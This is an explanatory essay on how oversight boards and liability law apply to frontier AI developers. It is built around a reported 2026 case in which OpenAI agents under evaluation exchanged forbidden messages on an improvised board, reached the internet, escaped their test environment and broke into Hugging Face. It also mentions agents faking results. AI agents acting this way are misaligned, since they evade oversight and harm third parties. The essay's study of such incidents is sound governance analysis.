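# Oversight Boards and Liability Rules for Advanced AI Developers

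## The problem that boards and liability rules are meant to solve

An oversight board is a body that reviews a company's decisions and should be independent of the managers who make them. Some boards can only advise, while others can order a stop. A liability rule determines who must pay when an activity causes harm. Both are far older than artificial intelligence, and founders, investors, judges and lawmakers now apply them to AI developers, the companies that build AI systems. (A deployer puts a system to use in a product or service. The largest AI companies do both.)

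An AI developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, how tightly to contain it and when to release it, and people outside the company may be harmed if it decides badly. Oversight boards and liability rules both address this problem. A board can raise those people's interests before a decision takes effect, while liability rules give a company that expects to pay for harm a financial reason to prevent it.

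### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share models, data and code. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and it ran them in an isolated test environment with some safeguards off so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages that the test setup should have prevented, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

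OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, which describes several missed chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline and opened a security incident, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see what it implied, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

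Hugging Face noticed the attack first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI went public on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July.

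Much of the immediate loss fell on Hugging Face. The intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, and the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the matter to law enforcement. Its chief executive chose not to sue, but he wants $100 million in computing power from OpenAI and the release of the agents' full activity records, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI also had losses. The agents got into its research infrastructure too, and the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

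The on-call staff in June and the incident responders in early July were best placed to prevent the break-in. Above them were OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to management, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI names both as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. It also plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that in June it wasn't especially clear who had the power to stop a run. The company now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

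### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In an invented example, a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points, so it prevents $20 million of expected loss and is worth having. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, it would be spending $10 million to save itself an expected $2 million, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will turn the precaution down.

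A similar problem appears in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI would have paid for the computing power needed for wider monitoring, while part of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group that sued OpenAI on 29 September, accuses the company of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "without merit" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

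Still, the incident doesn't prove that anyone weighed the costs and chose to skimp. The on-call staff who misread the alert may have made an honest mistake, and the prospect of a larger bill would not by itself have helped them understand it.

Outsiders also know much less than the developer does. Customers and investors cannot reward care that they cannot see, and victims cannot make a claim without knowing who attacked them. METR's inquiry illustrates how much outsiders depend on the developer. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from what they published. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of who noticed what, and when, relies on the company's word. METR also said it worried that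 its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

Legal compulsion can narrow the gap. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued on 16 November. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly reported 27 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested those figures, and they do not mean 80 successful attacks. Other developers have had such incidents too. METR has documented 44 cases across major developers in which agents defied their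 users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a model to test it longer may lose customers, staff and its place at the front of the field to one that does not. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that each developer can slow its own work but not the others', so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that one firm's carelessness also weakens its competitors' reasons to be careful. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The company replies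 that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. SDP Noticias reports both statements in *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*. OpenAI's pause over the summer shows that a developer can slow down despite competition, but it paused after the harm, when attorneys general were already asking questions.

### Before the harm and after it

A board can intervene before a decision is final. Liability leads to a payment only after someone has been harmed, and it prevents harm only to the extent that the company expected to pay. The table covers the stages from a model's training to a court case.

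| Stage | What a board can do | What liability does | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Question, delay or refuse a training run | Gives the company a reason to weigh claims it may face later | An internal team sees warning signs in late May |
| Internal use and testing | Demand tighter containment or halt a test | The same, and harm at this stage can already support a claim | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July; testing resumes on 7 July |
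| Release | Advise against, delay or block it | Adds expected claims to the cost of releasing | None: the main model was a prototype |
| Harm | Order a shutdown and limit further damage | Gives the victim a possible claim | 11 to 13 July |
| Lawsuit | Change the practices that led to the harm | A court may order payment or a change in conduct | Suits on 29 September and 16 November |

The harm came out of a test, so a board whose authority began at release would have had nothing to vote on. A board with authority over testing would still have needed to hear about the alert of 27 June, which went no further than the on-call staff. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that in many cases agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems, he said, as Krishnan reported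 in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Because a board meets at intervals, it will mostly learn of such events when they are over, unless it sets rules in advance about what staff must stop and what they must report upwards.

The weak point of liability is delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a court rules. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation exists and a supplement afterwards. The line between before and after is also less clear than it appears in the table. The advocacy group wants an injunction, a court order that would restrict OpenAI's future conduct, and Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to temporarily halt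 the company's further development of its technology.

### The company's side: directors and their duties

A board of directors is the group of people with final legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, approves major decisions and can remove managers. An oversight board may be a committee of that board or a separate body with whatever powers the company's founding documents grant it.

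Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone else. In an ordinary company they owe it to the company and its shareholders, so they have limited room to spend heavily for the benefit of strangers. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with those of affected people and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating business, OpenAI Group PBC, has this form, and California's suit names both it and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group's directors must therefore consider the interests of a company like Hugging Face, but the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

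### The court's side: what makes a company pay

A tort is a wrong, other than breaking a contract, for which the victim can sue in a civil court, even if they had no prior dealings with the wrongdoer. Under US law, everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage.

A company that fails to take reasonable care is negligent. To decide what a sensible company would have done, courts look at safety statutes, expert opinion and industry practice. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case similar to the later Hugging Face break-in. Researchers testing a model's abilities have it write a computer worm, the worm escapes a flawed test environment, and the company may have to pay for the damage. A negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in would rely on the May and June warnings. OpenAI wrote in its technical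 report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have". The second wording is closer to the question a court would ask. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. They could conceivably extend it to frontier AI development, but they rarely add new activities.

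Product liability covers harm from a defective product and applies to those who make or sell it. It is partly strict and partly close to negligence, despite its reputation as strict liability, and the mix varies from state to state. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. Even if it does, the doctrine would be hard to apply to the July break-in, because OpenAI had not sold the prototype that did most of the damage. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, wants AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers.

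Whichever rule applies, the victim must show causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct led to the harm in a way the law recognises. Logs make this comparatively easy for Hugging Face, but someone who loses money because a criminal used an AI system to steal her bank password may never find out that AI was involved. Lotz notes that under a California law signed in 2025, a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

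A victim who wins a lawsuit receives compensatory damages, which repay the loss. For Hugging Face, these might cover the rebuilding and the forensic work. A court may add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct or deter others from it. The civil penalties in California's suit are separate from both kinds of damages because the state collects them. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could raise it a great deal.

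### Three kinds of harm

How much a board or a lawsuit can do depends heavily on the size of the harm and on who suffers it.

Courts are most familiar with injuries to identifiable people. Cedric Lacey is suing OpenAI over the death of his son Amaurie in June 2025, which he attributes to instructions from ChatGPT. His claims include strict product liability and negligent design, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. The facts may be hard to establish, but the case involves one victim and one family, and OpenAI could easily pay any award.

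Large harm to many third parties is harder for liability rules to handle. The Hugging Face break-in was a small example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks it as the most severe activity of its sort that the company has identified from its models, but its direct victims were a handful of organisations. A worm that damaged millions of computers could do enormous harm in total while costing each victim too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and the victims might live under many different legal systems. Judges also sometimes limit liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair.

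The third kind is catastrophe that no court could compensate for, because the dead cannot be repaid and a company can pay no more than it has. Once the possible damages exceed everything a developer owns, a worse disaster would not increase the amount it expects to pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law cannot give a company enough financial reason to guard against harm on that scale, and they turn to regulation in advance. A board with the power to order a halt, known as stop authority, could in principle also act in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that control over an irreversible decision is real only if someone can prevent it before it becomes irreversible. In the Hugging Face case, the last chance to do so inside OpenAI may have been the restart on 7 July, when the leaders handling the incident did not yet know what their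 colleagues had seen in May.

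## How an oversight board changes a company's decision

An oversight board can stop a dangerous decision only if the matter reaches the board, the evidence shows the danger, members recognise the danger and are willing to object, and managers obey in time. On 7 July, for example, a board would have been no better placed than OpenAI's incident leaders unless someone had told it about the earlier warnings.

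### A vote that the company went around

Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, had an outside ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The company consulted the board about a Taser-carrying drone, and the members studied it for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In the spring of 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot study, AI News reported. Up to that point the process had worked, since the members had been consulted and had time to study the proposal before they voted.

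A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other likely targets. The board had never considered that use. Before the announcement, its members had pleaded with the company to pull back, but Smith said he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned, accusing Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them (Policing Project, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, 2022). Axon halted the plan the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

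The resignations and the publicity around them probably had more effect than the vote. But members can resign only once, and when Axon later bought a maker of military drones, as The Markup's article recounts, the nine were no longer there to object. Still, in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had seen their influence in some of Axon's earlier decisions.

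### How much a board can stop

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a company's dangerous decisions reach its board. In 70% of those cases, the evidence is adequate and the members recognise the danger. They vote to stop 80% of the decisions they recognise as dangerous, and managers obey 90% of those orders in time. The board therefore stops about 40% of the company's dangerous decisions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40).

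If the company gave the board perfect evidence and filled it with experts who never missed a danger, the 70% would become 100%, but the board would still stop only about 58% of dangerous decisions. With all four figures at 90%, it would stop 66%. To stop nine in ten, each figure would have to exceed 97%. If the board could only advise, and managers took its advice half the time, it would stop 22%.

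A board will also stop some safe decisions. Suppose the company makes 100 decisions a year, five of them dangerous, and the board stops two of the dangerous ones and 5% of the 95 safe ones, or almost five. At $20 million for each needless delay, its mistakes cost $95 million a year. The board is then worth having only if the dangerous decisions it stops would have caused an average of nearly $50 million of harm each. A flaw in a minor product seems unlikely to cause that much harm, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid could easily cause more.

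Multiplying the percentages works only if each one refers to the cases that passed the previous step, and the steps probably tend to fail together. Managers who hide problems from a board are also more likely to resist its orders. For example, half of all companies might report every dangerous decision to the board and obey every order, while the other half report 60% of dangerous decisions and obey 80% of orders. The averages would still be 80% and 90%, but boards would stop 56% of dangerous decisions in the first group and only 27% in the second. Steps can also fail together when a danger is unfamiliar, because staff are less likely to report it and board members are less likely to understand it.

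Strengthening one step can also weaken another, because managers may show less to a board that can stop them. Making an advisory board's rulings binding might raise compliance from 50% to 90%, but the gain would disappear if the share of dangerous decisions reaching the board fell from 80% to 44%.

### Five design choices

A company that sets up a board has to settle its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions and resources.

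A board may advise on research priorities, partnerships and fundraising, review particular models, or interpret the company's ethical principles. Some boards concentrate on extreme risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of that company's directors. Strategic advice comes early, when plans are easier to change, but managers can ignore it more easily than a review of a particular release. By the time of that review, though, the company has paid to develop the model and may have promised customers a release date.

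The legal structure largely determines how independent the board is and how much it can learn. An outside board can be a separate legal entity under contract to the company. Its members don't depend on the company for their careers, and they could serve several developers and build up expertise. But they learn about the company's work slowly, and few companies will accept the constraint of an outside board. Employees on an inside board know whom to ask and can hear about a project while it is still a proposal, but their managers can dismiss them. In 2022 Twitter fired several members of its ethical AI team, which in effect closed the team.

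The choice of members affects how well a board recognizes problems and how willing it is to object. Existing boards have between five and 22 members. A larger board can cover more subjects and cases, while real discussion is easier on a smaller one, although a single conflict of interest matters more there. A company that picks every replacement can gradually change the board's direction. Members are more independent when they choose their own successors and the company cannot remove them over a decision it dislikes. They also need enough time for the work. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. That schedule may suit occasional advice, but it would hardly let members review every major training run at an AI developer.

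A board's voting rules can decide the outcome. Axon's board objected by a two-thirds majority, so a rule requiring three-quarters would have defeated the objection. At the other extreme, Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the launch. Suppose each member of a five-person board has a 70% chance of spotting a danger and a 5% chance of objecting to something safe. If the members judge independently, a majority vote stops 84% of the dangerous projects the board considers and almost none of the safe ones. If one objection is enough, the board stops nearly all the dangerous projects but also about 23% of the safe ones. In practice, members read the same documents and talk to each other, so both rules would miss more dangers than calculated here. It also matters who can call a meeting, because a board that meets only when the company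 invites it can do little in an emergency.

How binding a board's decision is depends on the legal instrument behind it. If a company breaks a contract with its board, a court will typically order compensation and leave the company's decision in place. Rights that come with a special class of shares, or that the company writes into its charter, are usually easier to enforce. A board without such rights can still publish its objections, and its members can resign.

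A board's resources include money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board year by year can use the budget as leverage, but paying several years ahead through a trust reduces this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a pooled fund for the outside supervisors they propose, so that no developer pays the people who scrutinise it. Information is harder to secure. Managers may leave out bad news, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. A board that can request records and speak to staff in private has some chance of noticing. Even whistleblowers' reports can be one-sided, so members need several sources.

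### Four forms of board

Most arrangements at AI companies resemble one of the forms in the table. A company may also combine forms, for example by having a management committee report to a committee of directors.

| Form | Who sits on it | Main advantage | Where it is likely to fail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee | Senior employees | Sees projects early | Members may not object to their own superiors | Google DeepMind's internal councils |
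| Committee of directors | Some of the company's directors | Can draw on the full board's authority over managers | Relies on managers for evidence and meets at intervals | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Outside advisory council | Academics and other outsiders | Can object in public | Managers can ignore or bypass it | Google's 2019 council; Axon's ethics board |
| Joint review panel | Representatives of partner companies | Each company can check the other | One partner may go ahead alone | Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board |

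Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it a week later, before it could review anything. Employees had petitioned against the appointment of a conservative think tank's president, and critics also objected to the choice of a drone company's chief executive. Another appointee resigned in protest. A less hurried selection, perhaps by a separate committee, might have saved the council, but it would still have been advisory, with no power to stop a product.

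Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses internal reviewers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and on what conditions. Its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Both councils can step in earlier than an outside council could. But their members work for the company whose projects they judge, and someone else makes the decision after a recommendation.

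Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels above which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in further products. In its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

The New Yorker has since reported that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which draws on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Both accounts could be true, because a review before the general release would not have covered an earlier test. If the magazine is right, a partner with its own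 product and users could start testing without the board's clearance. A technical lock that kept the model from running until both companies approved it would have made that harder.

### Training, internal use and internal audit

A board that sees only public releases will miss much of what a developer does with its most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers use those systems internally first. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do some of their work is valuable even before release. A developer may also keep a strong model to itself to stay ahead of competitors, and may never release it. Employees may then use the model with fewer safeguards than customers would get. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a model of this kind.

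Suppose that in the invented example, half of the dangerous decisions concern training or internal use. A board limited to public releases would then see 40% of all dangerous decisions instead of 80%, and stop only 20% of the total. A board with a wider remit still needs a definition of what counts as a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. No board can vote on all of these. Stix and colleagues therefore propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and a separate team that monitors internal systems and enforces the rules on their use.

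The board still needs a way to check whether managers' reports are true. Banks and listed companies usually rely on internal audit, a function that checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends it for AI developers, based on the "three lines" model. In this model, the staff who build and run a system manage its risks, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups for the board.

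*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Model auditors check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should. System auditors examine access controls, logs and incident response, and governance auditors examine whether the right people make decisions with the right information. A governance audit is the cheapest, but it can give false reassurance. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet staff had left known software flaws unrepaired. At an AI developer, auditors could send a realistic false alert through the monitoring system and see whether it reached anyone with the authority to stop a run.

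Audits and reviews can be too slow to affect a company's decision. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so one that began with the first warnings in late May would have finished, at best, around the time of the break-in on 11 July. Continuous automated checks could reduce some of the delay, but they are expensive to build, and someone has to check the automation too.

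Auditors also have to be independent of the people they audit. Schuett warns that senior managers can gain undue influence over the audit function, that audits slow work down, and that much depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Employees can see the most sensitive material but may look as though they are judging their own work. Outside firms look more independent, but they know the systems less well and create a security risk if they take confidential data away. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists when needed and can keep the most sensitive files within the company.

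### What companies have promised

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median score on governance was 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. A company could have scored 75% by copying the best provision on each point from the 12 frameworks.

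The companies did best on rules for deciding whether a model may proceed, where 10 of the 12 scored 50% or more. They did worse on measures for telling a board bad news and making sure someone acts on it. Seven scored 10% or less on having people who can challenge management, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft had the highest audit score, at 50%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board-level risk committee.

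The scores measure what companies have promised publicly, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that a company controls a fifth of its risks. Some companies may do more than they publish, and others do less. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the promised processes, and the boundaries between scores require judgement. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework. G42 came second on governance, with 38%.

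Companies also change their promises. Google DeepMind's framework used to name the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and a Google compliance council. Its third version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the document who is responsible. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the researchers had scored, so its 49% score applies to an older policy.

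OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its committee of directors, but 0% for internal audit. The alert of 27 June 2026, which came after the scoring, went no further than the on-call staff. One incident cannot validate or refute a scoring system, but this one suggests that a committee's score should depend partly on how information reaches it.

### A test for the power to say no

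Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test in *Who Can Say No?* They want developers to state publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Each answer must contain four things:

- the name of a person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect;
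- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that the company has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that it has done neither.

A developer could readily supply the date. The number of challenged decisions needs more care, because a company can inflate it by including trivial ones. The number of stops is also ambiguous, since frequent stops can mean either vigilant reviewers or careless earlier work. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to decisions that changed before anyone had to order a stop.

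Naming one owner for a decision is awkward when a board decides collectively. Under the test, a committee can't be the owner, so the owner would normally be the executive who approves the project, with the board's objections on the record. This would make it harder to blame an accident on a process that nobody controlled. But the executive might choose whatever is easiest to defend, and lobbyists and attackers would know whom to pressure if the name were public. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge both problems. As a partial remedy, they propose judging the decision by what its owner knew at the time and letting an outside supervisor keep the evidence confidential.

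To pass the test, OpenAI would have to name the person responsible for its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts and publish how often responders meet the limit. It did shut down the prototype on 25 July, but that was two weeks after the break-in began.

Companies can test a stop in advance, and NVIDIA's framework already includes regular safety drills. But a drill mainly shows that the alert arrives, staff know their roles and the system shuts down. It is weaker evidence of whether a chief executive would accept an order that delayed an important launch. A company that has never stopped or tested anything can also pass the test by saying so. This rewards honesty, which is useful to outsiders, but passing does not show that anyone could prevent a disaster.

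There is little direct evidence for the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older mechanisms, including referees and second medical opinions, which they call "principles, not proof". Three of the paper's four authors declare that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The independent body that would judge companies' answers does not exist yet. If it did, its observers could learn more from a drill by holding it shortly before a planned release, without warning the managers whose launch it would delay.

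## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's board and safety committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later they agreed to reinstate him. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to halt a release, and in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the company keep this committee when it restructured.

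### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed investors to help pay for training its models, so it created a for-profit business that capped their returns. The nonprofit's board stayed in control, and the company's rules placed the mission above profit. This history comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews.

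By autumn 2023 several senior people had lost trust in Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, used internal messages and personnel files to compile about 70 pages of memos on Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This account of the memos comes from a New Yorker investigation, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also took concerns to the board.

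On 17 November Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The online book Neuron Makers names the three directors who made the decision with Sutskever: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The other two of the six board members were Altman and Brockman. In its public statement the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples, and Fortune (2023) wrote the next day of an "unexplained sin".

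The directors came under pressure from several sides. Brockman, who had chaired the board, said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls, according to New Yorker passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, pressed for his return, and Reuters reported that investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

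Pressure from staff was probably the main reason the board reversed Altman's dismissal. Employees signed an open letter demanding his return. The first signature was from Murati, who had complained about him to the board, and Sutskever signed too. The board gave in on the fourth day. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, the new board declared its "full confidence" in Altman and made him a director again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

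### Why the decision did not last

The directors had enough votes for the dismissal, which took effect at once, and no court overturned it. But the company depended on researchers who could resign and investors who could withhold money. If enough researchers had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled the business, but with few people to run it.

Some people see this as a failure of oversight. Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A more serious allegation is that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and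 found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to one of the New Yorker's reporters. If these accounts are right, the directors could not rely on what Altman told them and were unable to replace him with someone they trusted.

Others blame the directors, who announced the decision without evidence that employees could weigh or public statements from the executives who had complained. Even Mowshowitz, who is highly critical of Altman, writes in thezvi's *OpenAI #12* that the board "botched the firing" tactically, though he warns readers not to let that distract them from Altman's conduct.

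The directors had discussed removing Altman for weeks but told almost nobody outside their legal team, because they expected him to fight back if he found out. This explains why they didn't consult the staff beforehand, but the criticism of them still seems fair, because they had little to show the staff on the day, when secrecy no longer served a purpose. A better-prepared board might have lost too, since a good explanation would not have removed the investors' financial interest in keeping Altman.

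The episode is also imperfect evidence about a power to stop releases. Employees would lose much less from a two-month delay to one model than from the departure of a chief executive they want to follow, so they would be less likely to threaten to resign. But if a chief executive refused to accept the delay, the directors would have to be willing to dismiss him, and would then face the same pressures as in 2023.

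### What the safety committee may order

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed in May 2024, could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company turned it into an oversight committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed, Peters reported in The Verge.

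In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan. The final terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a statement that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

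Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Its special class of shares gives its board the sole right to appoint the business's directors, and the right to remove them. Under the business's founding certificate, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out this second route. The Foundation received 26% of the ordinary shares, so if every share voted and the Foundation objected, a removal would need the support of about 90% of the remaining shares. New share issues could dilute the Foundation's stake and make a removal easier.

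Not For Private Gain is a coalition of critics. Two of the statement's four signatories worked for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in September 2026. The signatories still judged the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

Under the most unusual term, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to show that the delay is good for the business. On other matters, such as lobbying, the directors may weigh profit against the mission. Even on safety, directors can disagree about what the mission requires. For example, a model that finds unknown software flaws could help criminals, but a director could sincerely argue for releasing it because it could also help defenders repair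 the flaws first.

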